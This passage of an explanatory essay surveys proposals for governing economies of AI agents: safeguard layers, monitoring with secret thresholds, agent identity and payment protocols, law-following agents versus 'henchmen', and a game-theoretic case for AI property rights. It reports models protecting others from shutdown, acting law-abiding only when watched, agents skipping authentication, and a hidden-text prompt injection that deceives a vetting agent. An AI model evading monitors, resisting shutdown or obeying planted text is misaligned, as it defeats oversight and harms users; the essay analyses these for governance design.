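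Tomašev and colleagues also worry about inequality, because early studies suggest that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They propose an auction, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, in which everyone's agent would receive the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power or data access. If two people wanted the same holiday apartment, one agent could give way in return for currency and spend it on something its user cared about more. The result counts as fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

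Even with equal budgets, a better agent would bid more cleverly and make better use of what it won, and people without agents would be left out. Wealthy users might also buy other people's currency unless the rules prevented it.

### Four layers of safeguards

A later paper by the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyze the trends, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results. With enough specialists, such a network might eventually do anything a person can. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI". There might be no clear moment when it arrives, and a developer that tested each agent separately would miss it.

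They propose four layers of safeguards, starting with the design of the market. Agents would work in a sandbox, a controlled environment connected to the outside world only through monitored gateways. Before doing risky work, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95 percent redundant text would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. If activity became dangerously fast, automatic circuit breakers would raise the cost of transactions or pause the market.

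The next layer would require each agent to resist manipulation by other agents, work inside its own smaller sandbox, and stop when an authorized overseer told it to. Stopping an agent is hard because the overseer also has to find and stop every task the agent has handed to others.

A third layer is monitoring software that would map which agents deal with each other and look for a group that keeps working together, gathers resources and suddenly solves harder problems. The exact detection thresholds would be secret, since agents that knew them could stay just below them. Trained people from several independent bodies could investigate and intervene.

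Regulation is the outer layer of control. Courts would need ways to assign responsibility for what a group of agents does, perhaps by treating the group as they treat a company. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and keep the worst out of the market by refusing to cover them.

This layer also includes the most direct limit on power, which is that no agent, owner or group of agents should gain an outsized share of the market's computing power or influence. Regulators could tax excessive accumulation and inspect anyone who seemed to be seeking power, and the market itself could impose quotas on a group that began to monopolize computing. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how large a share is too large. Enforcing any fixed limit would also require knowing who owns what. Under a 10 percent cap, for example, somebody who controlled five apparently unrelated companies could hold almost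 half.

Most of these safeguards are still ideas. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect well only if they fail for mostly unrelated reasons, so the layers shouldn't all rely on similar models.

### Tying an agent to a responsible person

Deposits, insurance and caps all require a way to tell who each agent belongs to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes systems outside the agents that could provide it. The paper compares them to traffic lights and license plates, which make roads safer without changing how people learn to drive.

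*Identity binding* connects an agent's actions to a person or company that the law already recognizes. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private unless a court asked for it, as internet providers do with their customers' names. An *agent ID* identifies one running session of a model, because two sessions of the same model can have different users and behave differently. If an agent splits a harmful job among helpers it creates, the ID can link them all to the original agent.

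The ID could also carry certificates stating, for example, that a person reviews the agent's purchases. But certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Chan and colleagues also want *rollbacks*, ways to void or undo what an agent has done, much as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. Rollbacks can't undo physical injury, and sellers may resist them because they could no longer count on a sale being final. Easy reversal could also make owners careless about supervising their agents, so owners might have to pay part of the cost.

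These measures reduce privacy. A system that can trace every agent can also expose a whistleblower who used one to contact a journalist. Chan and colleagues therefore think identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

### What is in use in 2026

Identity is the most advanced part of this infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write, finds the strongest agreement on special credentials for agents. Companies can already buy services that manage these credentials, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as one such service. But some popular agents ignore even the files that websites use to state what automated visitors may do.

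Companies are also developing payment systems for agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the details of a purchase, and the system returns a receipt. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a protocol for checkouts by agents, and Visa has one that confirms an agent's identity to merchants.

The chain weakens when one agent delegates to another. *AIP* (2026) points out that the two dominant communication protocols don't verify the first agent's authority to delegate, limit what the second may do, or record the handover. It lists seven properties that agent identity needs and finds no existing system with more than four. Agents may also fail to use the checks they have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions an evaluation in which agents sometimes agreed to skip authentication.

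| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credentials for a company's own agents | Commercial services available |
| Authority to pay | Several protocols |
| Authority passed between agents | Partial solutions and drafts |
| Monitoring | Mostly inside individual systems |
| Repairing harm | Less developed than identity |
| Limits on a group's power | Proposals |

### Duties without rights

Tracing an agent to its owner helps only if the owner could face legal consequences. Government officials often have legal immunity for what they do at work, so suing them afterward is a weak safeguard. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to build agents that obey the law even when users tell them not to.

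They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever doing so helps the user and they expect to get away with it. A henchman would usually avoid obvious crimes, because getting caught would hurt its user. There could be a market for henchmen, and a government staffed by them would lose the officials who now refuse unlawful orders.

Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and reason about them. Under their proposal, agents would have duties without becoming legal persons or gaining rights. Fines and lawsuits could discourage people from using henchmen in ordinary business. In government and other high-stakes settings, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Cloud companies might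 also keep henchmen off their computers.

Scholars haven't settled which laws agents should obey, or how strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues put constitutional law, criminal law and basic rules on injury to others ahead of more specialized laws, and might let an agent take some legal risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars but doesn't report a consensus.

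Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for duties without personhood in Spanish law, which recognizes entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe tax. Her more serious objection is the technical one that training may not give an agent lasting respect for the law. An agent might also learn to look law-abiding only when someone is watching, as some of the models that protected others from shutdown did.

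Even an agent that always followed the law would be a limited check on the people who make the law. A ruler who controlled the legislature could legalize a seizure of power and then order agents to carry it out. Agents that put constitutional law above ordinary statutes would be harder to use this way, but they would have to decide for themselves whether a statute was unconstitutional or wait for a court to rule.

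### Rights to trade, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that duties alone won't restrain a misaligned AI. Its owner wants to replace it with a more obedient system and can legally do so, and an AI that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from punishment. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems that match human abilities some rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, and it leaves out political rights such as voting.

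Their argument begins with a game between humanity and a misaligned AI. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

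Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and the AI faces the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because it benefits the AI at humans' expense and humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AI grows more capable. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to enforce it. Small contracts, by contrast, would benefit both sides. Humans might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cancer drug. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and an attack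 would end all future bargains.

To see how much trade would have to be worth, suppose that lasting peace brings each side an extra *T*. Leaving a peaceful opponent alone is then worth 3,000 + *T*, which beats the 5,000 from attacking once *T* exceeds 2,000. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace also requires trust. If one side thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability *p*, it should stay peaceful when

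(3,000 + *T*)*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

Each side must be more than 50 percent confident in the other when *T* = 3,000, but only a little over 33 percent confident when *T* = 4,000. In this model, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are no panacea.

People also need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage will provide it for longer than many expect. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 site inspections an hour, and a person can produce one of either. In the time the AI takes to do one inspection, it could produce ten designs, so it gains by hiring a person to do the inspection for less than the value of those ten designs. This works only while computing power is scarce, because an AI that can cheaply run another copy to do the inspections doesn't need the person.

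The strongest reason to reject these rights is that an AI could use them to gain power, since it could spend its wealth on computing power, lawyers and lobbyists. If growing wealth raised the AI's payoff for attacking peaceful humans from 5,000 to 8,000, trade worth 4,000 would no longer be enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights make any difference, their expected effect is good. An AI with property has something to lose, so the law can punish it for violence, fraud or attempts to gain too much power.

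That reply is convincing for crimes but less so for saving. Suppose AI systems began with a thousandth of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent. They would own half of the world's wealth after about 45 years without breaking a law. The rights would have to come with limits on accumulation like those in *Distributional AGI Safety*, and legislators would have to keep those limits in force while some of the richest parties in the economy lobbied against them.

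The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. In reality, one AI could attack while others traded, although those that profited from trade would have a reason to help stop the attack. Property rights might make AI systems better checks on one another. An AI that was promised a reward for reporting a plot could sue if its developer broke the promise, which would make the offer easier to believe.

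### One purchase, three agents

A hypothetical purchase shows how these pieces would work together. A hotel tells its purchasing agent to buy 400 certified smoke detectors for no more than $20,000. The purchasing agent pays another company's agent $50 to vet suppliers and hires a third agent to place the order. One supplier's website contains hidden text telling AI agents to report that the supplier's safety certificates are valid. The vetting agent obeys, so the ordering agent pays the supplier $18,000. The detectors fail inspection, and the supplier disappears.

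With working identity systems, the hotel could link each agent to its owner. But the ordering agent may have had no way to confirm that the purchasing agent was allowed to hire it, and the vetting agent's owner might be a company with no assets. If the agent had no registered owner, the method in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) might still identify its owner. An investigator gives the agent distinctive text to read, and the company that supplies the agent looks for that text in its records. This wouldn't help if the owner ran an open-weight model on a private computer, because no supplier would have records.

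The payment could go wrong even with a valid mandate. A signed mandate stops the ordering agent from buying televisions instead, but it can't show that a certificate is fake. It also may not stop two agents from each seeing $20,000 in the budget and spending it at the same moment. The protocol in *Provable Authority* prevents this by reserving the money before authorizing a payment. Holding the $18,000 in escrow until the detectors passed inspection would have prevented most of the loss, though honest suppliers would have had to wait for their money.

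To prove what happened, the hotel needs a record of what the vetting agent read, because the supplier could have since removed the hidden text. That record probably belongs to the vetting company, which has an incentive not to search thoroughly for it. A tamper-proof log would prevent later changes, but not omissions or false entries made when the log is written.

Someone then has to pay for the loss. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. But ordinary law still applies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer. The hotel could argue that the vetting company was negligent. The company might answer that the developer should have made its model resist hidden instructions,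 that the hotel's own agent chose the cheapest vetting service, and that the company's terms limit damages to the $50 fee.

A deposit would make recovery easier, but if the vetting agent had put down $2,000, the hotel would still have lost $16,000. If the agent had to deposit the full price of every purchase it vetted, 50 similar jobs at once would tie up $900,000, which only large companies could afford. Insurance is cheaper. If one job in a thousand led to an $18,000 loss, the expected cost would be $18 a job. But if thousands of vetting agents ran on the same model, the same hidden text could fool them all in one week and bankrupt the insurer.

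The marketplace could suspend the vetting agent, along with its owner so that the owner couldn't replace it with a copy. If the agent had its own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, the hotel could sue it directly. That might help the agent's owner more than the hotel, since the owner could leave the agent with little money and let it take the blame. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring agents to carry insurance and by keeping owners liable. Building agents to follow the law would have done little here, because the vetting agent was deceived, but it would matter if the supplier had offered the agent a bribe.

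### Who would run the registry and the marketplace?

Every remedy in that example gives power to whoever operates the system. The operator of a registry could cancel an agent's ID and leave it unable to earn. The operator of a marketplace would see what everyone bought and could favor its own agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. They don't say how to prevent such a capture beyond calling for robust technical and social solutions.

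Payment companies already have a power like this. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US documents. A registry of agents could do more damage, because losing an ID might shut someone out of every market at once.

Some likely operators also have their own interests. Google and OpenAI are frontier developers, and both are helping to write the rules for how agents pay. Publishing a protocol that anyone can use gives a company only limited control over it. But if either company also ran the main registry or marketplace, it would learn which of its competitors' agents sold best, and those competitors would need its permission to do business.

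Internet domain names are a partial model for avoiding this. Verisign keeps the master list of .com addresses, but it may not sell them to the public, and its contracts limit what it charges. Customers buy addresses from many competing companies and can move from one to another. Lawmakers could similarly bar the operator of an agent registry from running a marketplace or selling agents. Owners would also need to be able to take their agents' IDs and reputations to another marketplace, because otherwise leaving a bad one would mean starting again with no record.

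A registry spread over a blockchain would have no single operator to capture, but nobody would have clear authority to correct mistakes. Voters in a democracy could hold a government registry accountable, but it would give officials a list of whose agent did what. One body could hold the agents' IDs and another the owners' names, and they could match the two only with a court's permission.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping limits secret to make it harder for agents to cheat, but an owner then can't tell whether an agent was suspended for crossing a limit or for competing with the operator. An independent reviewer with access to the limits could check, provided that the operator neither chose nor paid that reviewer.
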